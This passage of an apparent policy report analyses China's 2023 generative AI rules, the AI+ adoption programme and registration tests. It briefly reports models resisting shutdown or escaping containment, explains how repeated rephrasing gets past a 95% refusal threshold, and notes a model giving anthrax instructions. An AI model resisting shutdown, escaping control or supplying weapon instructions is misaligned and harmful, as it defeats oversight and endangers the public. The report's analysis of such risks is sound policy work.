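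Han Kun Law Offices (2023) set the two texts side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*. The main differences are these:

| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public only. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt (Article 2) |
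| Principle | Support for home-grown innovation and a preference for "secure and trustworthy" software and data | Equal emphasis on development and security, with "inclusive and prudent" supervision (Article 3) |
| Banned content | A long list, ending with anything that might disrupt economic or social order | A similar list, limited to content that laws and regulations already ban (Article 4) |
| Accuracy of outputs | Outputs must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
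| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Identity of users | Providers must require real names | No such duty |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors (Article 10) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society (Article 17) |
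| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must stop it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline (Article 14) |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, correction orders and suspension (Article 21) |
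| Issuing bodies | The CAC | The CAC, the NDRC and five other agencies |

The accuracy standard was the draft's most impractical requirement. Singer and Sheehan call it "effectively impossible" to meet. They describe the four-part standard of truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity as covering both data and outputs, but in the draft it covered only training data, and a separate clause required outputs to be true and accurate. A company could not realistically have met either requirement for a language model. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer 1% of the time. The chance that a thousand answers in a row are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and a popular service produces a thousand answers quickly. The final text requires effort rather than a guarantee, and a company can at least show its effort.

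The exemption for research and internal use probably mattered more to developers. In the Chinese version of their analysis, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, say the exemption greatly lightened the burden on companies developing models. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own staff and had worried that they would have to comply. Duan and colleagues also write that the CAC substantially revised the draft in response to public comments.

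Other changes were smaller than they looked. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, inferred from the missing real-name clause that people could now use chatbots anonymously. But Kawashima points out that the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to collect users' identities, so the deletion may have changed little. The rule on security assessments was narrowed, but it still covers services that can influence public opinion. It draws on a 2018 regulation that counted blogs and chat services among them, so the provider of a public chatbot would struggle to argue that its product was not covered.

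The revision to Article 14 also looks lenient but is harder to classify. Li Aijun (2023), a scholar writing for the Chinese site of the *Global Times*, reads Article 14 as something like a "safe harbour", in which a company that deals properly with illegal output has stayed within the law. That would be a large concession, but Article 14 does not say that prompt action cancels liability, and Article 9 still makes providers legally responsible as producers of the content. Li's reading is a better guide to how regulators might enforce the rules than to what they promised.

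### Who pressed for the changes

Singer and Sheehan call the resistance to the draft unprecedented in Chinese AI policy. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Large technology companies lobbied more quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. The final text included many of the scholars' suggestions.

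The other pressure came from within the government. The CAC is closely tied to the Party's propaganda apparatus, and Kawashima finds that the aim of controlling public opinion shaped its draft more than industrial policy did. The draft gave regulators wide discretion even over a Chinese company that trained its model on Chinese data, whereas protectionism alone would have favoured Chinese companies.

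The NDRC, whose job is to promote economic growth, had reasons to object. It was also promoting reviews of new regulations for their effects on the economy and business confidence. It signed the final Measures second, after the CAC and ahead of the ministries of education, science, industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures reflects bureaucratic influence in China, and that such rankings affect budgets and careers. The NDRC's signature shows that it had a stake in the outcome, but not which clauses it changed.

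Premier Li Qiang met internet companies on 12 July, the day before the government published the Measures. Jia and Wang present the two events as part of the same turn towards industry. The meeting can't have caused the revision, because the CAC had approved the text in May and the agencies had already issued the order. The state of the economy more likely prompted both. Growth had been only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and American export controls had made the supply of advanced chips uncertain.

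### Which risks did the revision accept?

Regulators accepted some risk of inaccurate answers, poor training data and overuse by adults when they relaxed these duties. None of these is a catastrophic risk. Neither the draft nor the Measures mentions loss of human control over AI or requires developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The CAC therefore didn't remove any safeguards designed against those dangers when it revised the draft.

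The draft's clause on misuse was its only duty that touched a dangerous capability. It required providers to suspend or end service to people who broke the law or business ethics, and its examples included spam, online hype and writing malicious software, which can do serious damage. The final text replaces the examples with a general reference to illegal activities, but providers must still act against such users and must now also keep records and report to the authorities. The final version of this duty is arguably stricter, though it only covers misuse that a provider has already discovered.

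The word "security" in the Measures is a poor guide to the danger regulators had in mind. The security assessment comes from the 2018 regulation, which Kawashima says addressed the spread of harmful information and uncontrolled social mobilisation. The word "uncontrollable" can also mislead. Gong (2023), in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, warned of AI's "uncontrollable risks" but gave fraud as the example. Abroad, people were already discussing a wider range of dangers. Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, list misinformation, bias, lost jobs and fears of an "AI apocalypse" among the matters any government has to weigh. Of these, the drafters of the Measures dealt with misinformation and bias.

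The research exemption matters for catastrophic risk because the Measures do not cover a model that stays inside a laboratory, and such a model could be dangerous before the public uses it if it escaped its developers' control or someone stole it. The draft would have applied its content and data rules to developers, but these rules would not have made such a model much safer. The revision therefore left a gap in coverage without removing a protection, and it is weak evidence that anyone considered the danger and accepted it.

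When the Party loosened its information controls to catch up, it kept the content that mattered most to it illegal. The change mostly replaced a guarantee that was impossible to meet with a duty to try. A defender of the recklessness claim could still argue that the Party cares about controlling information more than almost anything, so if it loosened even those rules, it would surely loosen rules against a remote catastrophe. This argument has some force, but it overstates what the Party gave up.

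Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening. A social media post can reach millions of people, but a chatbot answers one user at a time, so an occasional forbidden remark about Tiananmen does not endanger the Party's control. If so, regulators relaxed because they thought the risk was lower, not because they had become more willing to bear it. A chatbot's mistakes are also easy to correct afterward, so accepting many small ones does not show that officials would accept an enormous, irreversible failure.

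### What stayed binding

The final text of Article 4 still requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, damages the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. Providers must label generated images and video. They must also explain during inspections where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

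Enforcement began before the Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, according to Han Kun's lawyers, a leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The operator said the apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and cited the existing rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and similar generated content.

Chinese developers also had to get through the filing process. Asian Legal Business reports that Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and five other companies and institutions opened their models to the public in late August. That was about five months after Baidu had first shown Ernie Bot to invited users. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. That growth suggests that the requirement had become manageable, although companies also had more products to file by then.

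### Did the rules serve industry or the public?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China's AI rules do more for industry than for the public. She finds that the Interim Measures and later local legislation offer ordinary people little protection. In her view, they mainly signal to companies and officials that the state wants AI to grow, and help those groups coordinate. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but warns that regulation could fall behind the technology, which could lead to accidents or even disasters.

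The 2023 revisions support much of this. PwC notes in its August 2023 briefing that the final rules dropped the fines and the power to terminate a service, and Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun calls the final duties more restrained. MLex's *China's generative AI rules leave more room for industrial development* (2023) goes further and says the rules place development before security. Article 3 gives the two equal emphasis, but the deleted duties fit MLex's reading better than the article's wording does.

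The deleted fines were a weak deterrent, however, because the maximum was 100,000 yuan (about $14,000 at the time), which was negligible for a company like Baidu. Regulators could still suspend a service, a much greater threat to a company with millions of users, and impose penalties under other laws, including those on data and cybersecurity.

The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* argues instead that the main purpose of the rules was still to assert control. Singer and Sheehan say the detailed technical standards that followed were "still highly burdensome", although they gave developers a clearer way to comply. CAC teams audited models' answers to politically sensitive questions, and preparing for these audits takes companies time and money.

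The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because compliance can be expensive for companies without protecting the public much. If a developer spends its compliance budget training a model to avoid forbidden statements about Taiwan, users are no safer from fraud or dangerous advice. Zhang goes too far if she means that the public got nothing, since the Measures kept duties on personal data, minors and complaints. But her warning about accidents matters for the claim that China is reckless. She describes a government that may fail to regulate a danger in time, and that delay can come from inattention as easily as from a willingness to take the risk.

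### Tightening and loosening since 2017

Singer and Sheehan divide their cycle between control and growth into four periods, and the 2023 episode falls in the third. Leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind and need growth:

| Period | How leaders saw China's technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020, "Go-Go Era" | Catching up with the United States | Growth of around 6.5% a year; China's share of global equity investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | Heavy state investment, little regulation |
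| 2020 to late 2022, "Crackdown Era" | Level or ahead, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Action against technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025, "Catch-Up Era" | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; property investment fell 10% in 2022 | Softer rules for generative AI; delay of a national AI law |
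| Since early 2025, "Crossroads Era" | Confident again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak; venture investment in AI startups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025 | Rapid adoption of AI alongside new controls |

The crackdown is the clearest case of the Party putting control ahead of growth. The government stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from going public in November 2020. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021 and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi that July, just after Didi listed its shares in the United States. It also largely destroyed the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. But none of these measures aimed to make AI less dangerous, so they don't show that the Party would also sacrifice growth for safety.

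The timing fits the account less neatly than the table suggests. The CAC and two ministries adopted the deepfake rules in November 2022, in a year of very low growth, and the rules took effect in January 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The draft on generative AI, the strictest text, came three months later, when leaders supposedly felt behind. Singer and Sheehan say that regulators were at first following their usual approach. That is plausible, because agencies take time to change direction, but a cycle with a long enough lag can fit almost any sequence of events.

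The earliest period also fits poorly with Singer and Sheehan's claim that confidence and growth first diverged in 2025. By their own figures, the economy grew steadily between 2017 and 2020, while leaders thought China was behind in AI and regulation was light. Perhaps technological confidence affects regulation more than growth does. Or, as Singer and Sheehan mention, regulation may have been light because the technology was new and nobody had written the rules.

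If confidence matters most, we would expect China to have tightened its rules after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and there were early signs that it did. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly surrendered their passports. In March 2025, regulators adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content from that September.

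Since Singer and Sheehan published their four-period account in July 2025, the government has both tightened control over AI and promoted its use. The State Council's 70% target for AI adoption is a strong push for growth, while the amended Cybersecurity Law pairs support for AI research with risk monitoring. The account does not easily explain this combination because it treats control and growth as opposite ends of one scale. A government can promote AI in factories while restricting chatbot output, and it can watch DeepSeek's staff closely because it wants DeepSeek to succeed.

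The account also does not separately consider fear of the technology itself, which has become more visible in China since 2025. In *China Daily*'s *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence. The interview's headline was "Better slow than sorry", nearly the opposite of "not developing is the greatest insecurity". *China Daily* is a state newspaper and was willing to print these views, though it noted that they were not necessarily its own.

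Seven months later, TC260, the committee that sets China's main cybersecurity and AI standards, used similar language. In a September 2026 text quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, it wrote that AI had begun to show a self-accelerating trend, including recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of AI outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". The text also covered industry reports of models that resisted being shut down or escaped containment. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for international limits on advanced AI and has an interest in finding encouraging signs. A call for vigilance also does not oblige any company to act.

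Neither technological confidence nor economic growth readily explains why TC260 would raise these dangers. Concern about them may be the beginning of a third influence on Chinese policy. The 2023 episode doesn't show how strong that influence would be if it conflicted with catching up, because the CAC was choosing between growth and control of information, and no duty to prevent a catastrophe was at issue.

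## What does the AI+ initiative commit China to, and which risks does it accept?

"AI+" is short for AI plus a sector, as in "AI+manufacturing", and the name comes from "Internet+", a 2015 campaign to put older industries online. Because AI+ directs public money and officials' effort, it is better evidence of what the government will risk for growth than a slogan would be.

Chinese leaders introduced the programme in stages. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, trace it to the Government Work Report of March 2024, the premier's annual report to the legislature. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, dates the launch to an economic conference that December. The cabinet published the details on 26 August 2025 as opinions, a type of directive that sets goals and leaves most of the means to lower levels (in English, State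 Council, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, 2025). Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, says the NDRC actually wrote the document. He ranks it below the national AI plan of 2017 and the generative AI rules of 2023, but above the many other rules and standards on AI.

AI+ then entered the 15th Five-Year Plan. Kong and Li note that the October 2025 proposals spread AI across science, industry, culture, public services and governance. The March 2026 outline added a short passage on AI and employment.

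### Six areas and two numbers

The State Council wants AI in six areas:

- **Science and technology:** large scientific models, shared datasets, and joint work with fields such as biomanufacturing and quantum technology.
- **Industry:** factory design and production, crop breeding, farm drones, and services such as finance, law and logistics.
- **Consumption:** AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, wearables and companion apps.
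- **Public welfare:** skills training, AI tutors, assisted diagnosis, and care for children and the elderly.
- **Governance:** government paperwork, city infrastructure, disaster warning, policing and control of cyberspace.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source AI, help for developing countries, and a governance framework centred on the United Nations.

It also set targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for what the State Council's Chinese original calls 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, roughly "the adoption rate of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents". Terminals are devices, including phones, cars and smart home equipment. Agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Singer and Colville both go further than the text. Singer describes the 2030 target as deploying AI applications across 90% of wide swaths of the economy, and Colville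 described the 2027 target as 70% penetration of the economy and society.

The drafters didn't say whether the rate is a share of people, households or companies. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether it covers the six areas or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most said the text wasn't clear. He thinks the targets are close to impossible to meet and mostly symbolic.

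How hard the targets are to meet depends on what the adoption rate counts, which is undefined. Suppose it counts people who own at least one qualifying device, everyone replaces their phone every three years, and every new phone qualifies. Nearly everyone would then own one within three years, even if no factory had changed anything. If the rate counts companies that let agents run their main operations, 70% by 2027 is unrealistic.

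Officials began to fill the gap in 2026, when the industry ministry and other departments introduced national standards for defining, grading and testing AI terminals, according to the CCID research institute (赛迪研究院), which works under that ministry. The standards don't specify whose devices to count.

### From Beijing to Liaoning

Sheehan describes AI+ as "call-and-response". The central government names a technology as a priority, and local officials respond with whatever projects they can think of, expecting better performance marks and faster promotion. After the 2017 plan, one Beijing police branch spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Many such projects were wasteful, but Sheehan believes the campaign still sped up the industry's development because companies and investors quickly followed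 the officials.

Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, drew up its AI plan before the State Council issued its opinions. The Liaoning Provincial Government's *辽宁省促进人工智能创新发展实施方案* (2025) is dated 5 June 2025, eleven weeks earlier. By 2027 the province wants a core AI industry worth 100 billion yuan, more than 300 sizeable AI companies and at least 100 AI applications that others can copy. The 100 billion yuan target measures the industry's size, not how many people or companies in Liaoning use AI, so the province could reach it by selling robots to the rest of China.

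State-owned companies are the obvious first customers because the government can tell them to buy. Liaoning's plan includes a campaign for them to "embrace AI", preferential public procurement, and vouchers that lower the cost of computing. *Liaoning Advances the First Batch of 11 AI Application Scenarios* (2025) describes an effort to make the first 11 uses of AI in these companies pay for themselves. In Jiangsu, ten provincial state companies presented their needs to AI suppliers in April 2026, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Provincial SOEs Launch AI Application Scenarios* (2026). The national regulator of state-owned assets was among the eight bodies behind MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the industry ministry's plan for factories.

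Cities then set their own targets. *抚顺市促进人工智能创新发展实施方案*, the plan of Fushun, a smaller city in Liaoning province, calls for at least 3,000 petaflops of computing power by the end of 2027. Liaoning's target for the whole province is at least 5,000, and it has named Shenyang and Dalian as its two main centres. If one secondary city plans for 60% of the provincial minimum, the cities together may well build more than anyone needs. Liaoning's drafters warned against a stampede ending in "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition in which everyone does the same thing.

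Some local governments have gone beyond the national targets. In December 2025, Chongqing promised over 70% adoption by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and over 80% by 2027, in its action plan *重庆市推动"人工智能+"行动方案* (2025). Jiangsu kept the national target of 90% by 2030 and added a target for an AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's Jiangsu unveils AI action plan to boost smart economy* (2026).

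Chongqing's five-year AI plan of July 2026, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划* (2026), sets a deadline for AI adoption before the city has a way to measure whether it has met it. The plan leaves the 2025 adoption rate blank, and the city still plans to set up statistics for its "intelligent economy". A target like this rewards officials for visible activity and gives them less reason to check whether a system works well, which could lead to careless deployment.

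### Will it work?

Sheehan and Singer both doubted in September 2025 that AI+ would succeed. The usual method needs money, and Sheehan points out that government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also fell, from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and investors who had lived through the crackdown on technology companies were slow to trust the government again.

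AI is also harder to adopt than the internet services of the 2010s. A restaurant could join a delivery platform in an afternoon, but a hospital, in Singer's example, needs months or years to fit AI to its procedures, existing systems and the law. He concluded that most AI+ projects would stall. He also warned the US government not to weaken its guardrails on frontier AI out of fear of a Chinese plan that would probably fall short.

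Sheehan also made the optimistic case. Rich places such as Shanghai and Guangdong still have money and can work out the problems for everyone else. Chinese robotics companies are close to the factories that would use their machines. The opinions also give officials political cover to experiment and may encourage judges to let developers train on copyrighted work, both at little cost. On balance, he leaned towards the pessimists. If China does spread AI quickly over the next decade, he expects an economic recovery, cheaper technology and stubborn entrepreneurs to deserve the credit.

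The figures available since then show growth, though they don't settle the argument:

- In Sichuan, revenue from AI applications reached 5.79 billion yuan in 2025, up 92.4%, according to Huanqiu's report on the province's AI+ plan (2026). That is small beside the province's goal of a 400-billion-yuan AI industry by 2030.
- IDC, a market research firm, found that more than 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to use generative AI in core work such as research and customer service. Leading companies are the likeliest to adopt early, and over 30% had trouble controlling the cost.
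- The National Bureau of Statistics surveyed 200 manufacturers in Hefei, and Wei (2026) reports marked benefits. Hefei has subsidised AI for years, so it isn't a typical city.

Some impressive figures measure the use of older digital technology rather than AI. China Daily reports that 86.7% of Liaoning's companies used digital design tools at the end of the first quarter of 2026, but a company can use such tools without AI.

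### What the safety clauses require

Safety is the last of the 14 numbered sections in the State Council's opinions on the AI+ initiative. The opinions call for preventing risks from "black-box model effects, hallucinations, and algorithmic bias". A black-box model is one whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and a hallucination is a confident false answer. The opinions also call for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. They don't mention humans losing control of AI or AI helping people build weapons.

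Unlike the adoption targets, the safety clause has no deadline or measurable goal. It also doesn't tell any company what to do. Neither the clause nor the targets name a separate responsible body, since the NDRC coordinates the whole programme. Officials seeking promotion can more easily show that adoption rose than that they prevented an emergency.

Local governments have filled in some of the blanks:

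| Government | Growth or adoption goal | Safety provision | Responsible for safety | Number or deadline for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Council, August 2025 | Adoption over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | No specific body | None |
| Liaoning, June 2025 | AI industry of 100 billion yuan by 2027 | Similar systems for large models, plus data and network security | Six provincial bodies jointly | None |
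| Chongqing, July 2026 | Adoption over 90% by 2030 | Limits on illegal training data and on unacceptable output | No specific body | At most 5% illegal data and at least 90% acceptable output by 2030 |

Chongqing's plan is the most surprising of the three because, on paper, it ranks its safety limits above its adoption target, the opposite of what we would expect if the recklessness claim were true. The city classes 11 of the plan's 13 indicators, including the adoption rate, as "anticipatory" (预期性), which in Chinese planning means an expectation. Only the two safety limits are "binding" (约束性).

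But both limits concern content. They address a model's training data and whether its ordinary answers are acceptable, so a model could satisfy them and still be able to design a pathogen. They are also loose, since a 90% pass rate allows one bad answer in ten. That error rate may be acceptable for a chatbot, but not for a system that controls the valves in a chemical plant.

The opinions are more cautious about some uses of AI than others. The State Council wants to "accelerate" AI in science and farming, but asks for an "orderly" approach to medical diagnosis and city infrastructure, and a "safe, steady, and orderly" one inside government. It evidently recognized that mistakes do more harm in some settings than in others.

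The State Council and Liaoning province also openly accept the risk that projects will fail and waste money. The State Council wants better systems of "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" for AI applications, and Liaoning wants a similar mechanism for excusing and correcting mistakes. Huanqiu's *2500亿目标!辽宁力拓创投新版图* reports that the province used the phrase "risk tolerance" (风险容忍) in a November 2025 policy on investment funds, where it meant excusing fund managers who did their duty and still lost public money. Excusing failure does make officials bolder, and a bold official may approve a system that isn't ready, but tolerating failed projects is very different from accepting mass death.

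### Diffusion risk and frontier risk

Spreading AI can lead to faulty deployments, such as a hospital relying on a model that misreads scans. It can also put people out of work, waste money, and leave institutions unable to work without AI. The catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, come mainly from building more powerful AI.

China's enthusiasm for AI+ is weak evidence about its tolerance for frontier risk, because a country could reach 90% adoption with existing models, and a laboratory could build an uncontrollable model without wide adoption. Sheehan notes that the opinions contain no mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and little about frontier models. He thinks the Party's priority is probably applications, though he can't rule out the analyst Julian Gewirtz's suggestion that the public emphasis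 on them hides a push for AGI.

AI+ could slow frontier work, because chips running a factory's quality checks aren't available to train new models. But paying customers also give laboratories money to develop their next models. The AI+ opinions also support new model designs and very large computing clusters. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post interprets the policy's emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of ambitions well beyond immediate uses.

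Local plans can be more ambitious than the national one. Chongqing's plan includes research on AGI that can teach itself and "evolve", and the city encourages companies to build agents that keep learning after release.

Open-source AI is one area where spreading AI directly affects catastrophic risk. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. The State Council promotes open models without making an exception for dangerous ones. Singer's later essay, *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, reports that experts convened by TC260 have considered whether terrorists might misuse such models and whether AI might help novices make biological weapons. If the State Council received those warnings and kept promoting open release, that would be real evidence that it tolerates the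 risk. But Singer calls these the more speculative of the experts' concerns, and officials may have thought so too. Chongqing's later plan also backs open source but adds routine risk checks on open models.

Diffusion and frontier risk also overlap in critical infrastructure. Soon after the opinions, the NDRC and the energy regulator issued a plan for "AI+energy" that covers electric utilities, coal mines and offshore drilling. Under the plan, as summarised by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies should use AI to predict equipment faults, balance renewable supply with demand, and take over dangerous work. Much of this would make people safer, for example by replacing coal miners with robots. Many of the uses in Chongqing's plan for pipes, bridges and power lines also involve monitoring for faults, so a failure would mean a missed warning rather than a wrong action.

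The danger grows when an agent can act by itself and many sites run the same one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 substations each use an agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about one substation fails each day, which engineers can handle. If the agents share a model and one flaw affects them all at once, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 substations fail together about once every 1,000 days. A more capable model might make such errors rarer but make a deliberate attack, or an agent pursuing the wrong goal, much more harmful.

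Dependence makes the problem harder to fix. In 2025 Chinese technology companies had to turn off AI functions nationwide during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating. Singer cites this as an example of AI disrupting education, but it also shows that the state could still switch off part of the technology. If agents ran the power supply, switching them off would do far more damage, and officials would hesitate to order it.

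Chongqing's plan addresses at least some of these risks. It proposes exploring limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, testing them in a controlled "sandbox", and creating a security "circuit breaker" with one-button control. These proposals address loss of control more directly than anything in the national safety clause, but they are tentative, unlike the firm plan to develop self-improving agents.

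### Jobs: a test of whether the programme bends

Officials have come to recognise the risk AI+ poses to employment while the programme is running. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes asking about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank the risks of the coming decade. Employment rose from sixth of seven in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. The groups were small and Sheehan calls the exercise unscientific, but policy documents also show growing concern about employment.

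Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing driverless taxis. In June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the complaint spread across social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had brought the service to a halt by ordering cars and cancelling them, though he could not confirm it. The Party watches this kind of anger closely. Singer thinks successful AI adoption could cause such unrest, because the faster AI spreads, the less time the state has to deal with displaced workers and unemployed graduates.

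The government's response began with a sentence in the AI+ opinions that translators disagree about. CSET's version calls for more use of AI "in employment risk assessment", which suggests that AI would do the assessing. Sheehan's version calls for assessing the risk that AI poses to employment. The rest of the sentence is about reducing the impact on jobs, which fits his reading better. A national standard finalised a couple of months later included guidance on how to make such assessments.

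That guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment, but Sheehan had seen nothing concrete two months later. The new Five-Year Plan says China should address AI's effect on jobs. The strongest measure was a Beijing arbitrator's ruling that a company had broken the law by dismissing a worker because AI could do the job. The city's labour bureau publicised the case and the state news agency endorsed the reasoning. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow layoffs and buy time. Generous support for people who lose their jobs looks unlikely, because Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks breeds idleness.

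None of this lowered the adoption targets. In 2026, after the concern had reached national policy, Jiangsu, Sichuan and Chongqing all committed to 90% adoption. At Sichuan's briefing in May, a senior official said the province was facing up to changes in employment. Huanqiu's report on the briefing also praises a convenience store chain for using AI to cut labour costs by 18%. In its plan, Chongqing promises a mechanism for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, including an AI system to predict unemployment.

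So far, the government has recognised the risk of job losses and responded by adding protections around AI+ without slowing it down. This supports the recklessness claim a little. Job losses are visible and gradual, and they threaten the stability the Party cares about most, so they should have been the danger most likely to slow the programme. Officials also paid attention only after the public got angry, and a catastrophe might come without that warning.

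A government that won't slow AI adoption to save jobs could still accept some safety restrictions. Companies adopt AI partly to save labour, so protecting every job would mean giving up much of what AI+ is for. But testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, or keeping autonomous agents away from the controls of a power station, would leave most of the programme untouched.

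## Which limits does China place on AI, and do they cover catastrophic risk?

Chinese companies must test a chatbot and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public, so the state can already hold back an AI product. But the tests mostly check for illegal speech, and the texts in which officials discuss losing control of AI are mostly non-binding.

These are the main measures, from the most binding to the least:

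| Measure | Force | Harm it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public generative AI services, under the 2023 Interim Measures | Binding | Illegal and politically unwelcome output |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Deception by AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
| Rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence, and harm to children and vulnerable users |
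| AI article of the amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Law, but it gives tasks to the state rather than to companies | "Risk" in general |
| Thresholds for training data and refusals, November 2025 | Recommended standard that regulators use in registration | The same harms as registration |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Security flaws and "operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | A very wide range, including loss of control |
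| Third Plenum decision, July 2024, and Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Statements of intent | Large threats to public safety; "unprecedented risks" |

### How a public AI service gets registered

The CAC built this system on an earlier one, a registry it created under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see on apps such as Douyin. As Singer and Sheehan explain, those rules also taught regulators which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. For a generative AI service, the process now runs roughly like this:

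1. The company works out whether its service can influence public opinion. Nearly any open chatbot can, so nearly all of them have to register.
2. It checks its training data. At least 96% of the material must count as safe.
3. It asks the model questions designed to draw out forbidden answers. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. It submits the results to the local office of the CAC, which runs its own tests and passes the application to the national office.
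5. If the CAC accepts the application, the company can launch the service and must display its registration number. An app that only calls on a registered model needs a lighter, local registration.

The two percentages come from a standard that took effect in November 2025. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a Kyrgyz news item based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists subversion of the state, violence, discrimination and unlawful use of images among the unsafe material. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the standard. It is formally only a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to get through step 4.

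The CAC registered 302 services in the first two years, so it is clearly not using the system to keep chatbots off the market.

A 95% refusal rate makes more sense for speech than for weapons. The Party can tolerate an occasional forbidden remark, but someone who wants a recipe for a pathogen can keep rephrasing the question and needs only one good answer. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. Real attempts are not independent, but a determined person also learns from each refusal.

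DeepSeek-R1, which gave the China Media Project the anthrax instructions, is known for refusing political questions. Its developer evidently trained it to refuse those questions, but put less effort into making it refuse dangerous requests like the one about anthrax.

### Labels and companions

The labelling rules of September 2025 require providers to mark AI-generated material with both a visible notice and data hidden in the file. They target fraud, rumours and impersonation, and the CAC has enforced them. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, cites a CAC notice of late April 2026 and a report that the regulator had penalised platforms for missing labels. Separately, 24.KG reports that regulators deleted about 960,000 pieces of "illegal or harmful" content in three months.

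The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that act as friends or partners. The CAC's December 2025 draft told providers to watch for signs of addiction and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. These rules protect users from serious harm and are hard to explain as censorship, but they don't address what a more capable system could do to people who aren't using it.

The Cybersecurity Law outranks all these regulations, but unlike them, its new AI article imposes no obligations on companies. The article matters because it gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules later.

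### What the leadership has asked for

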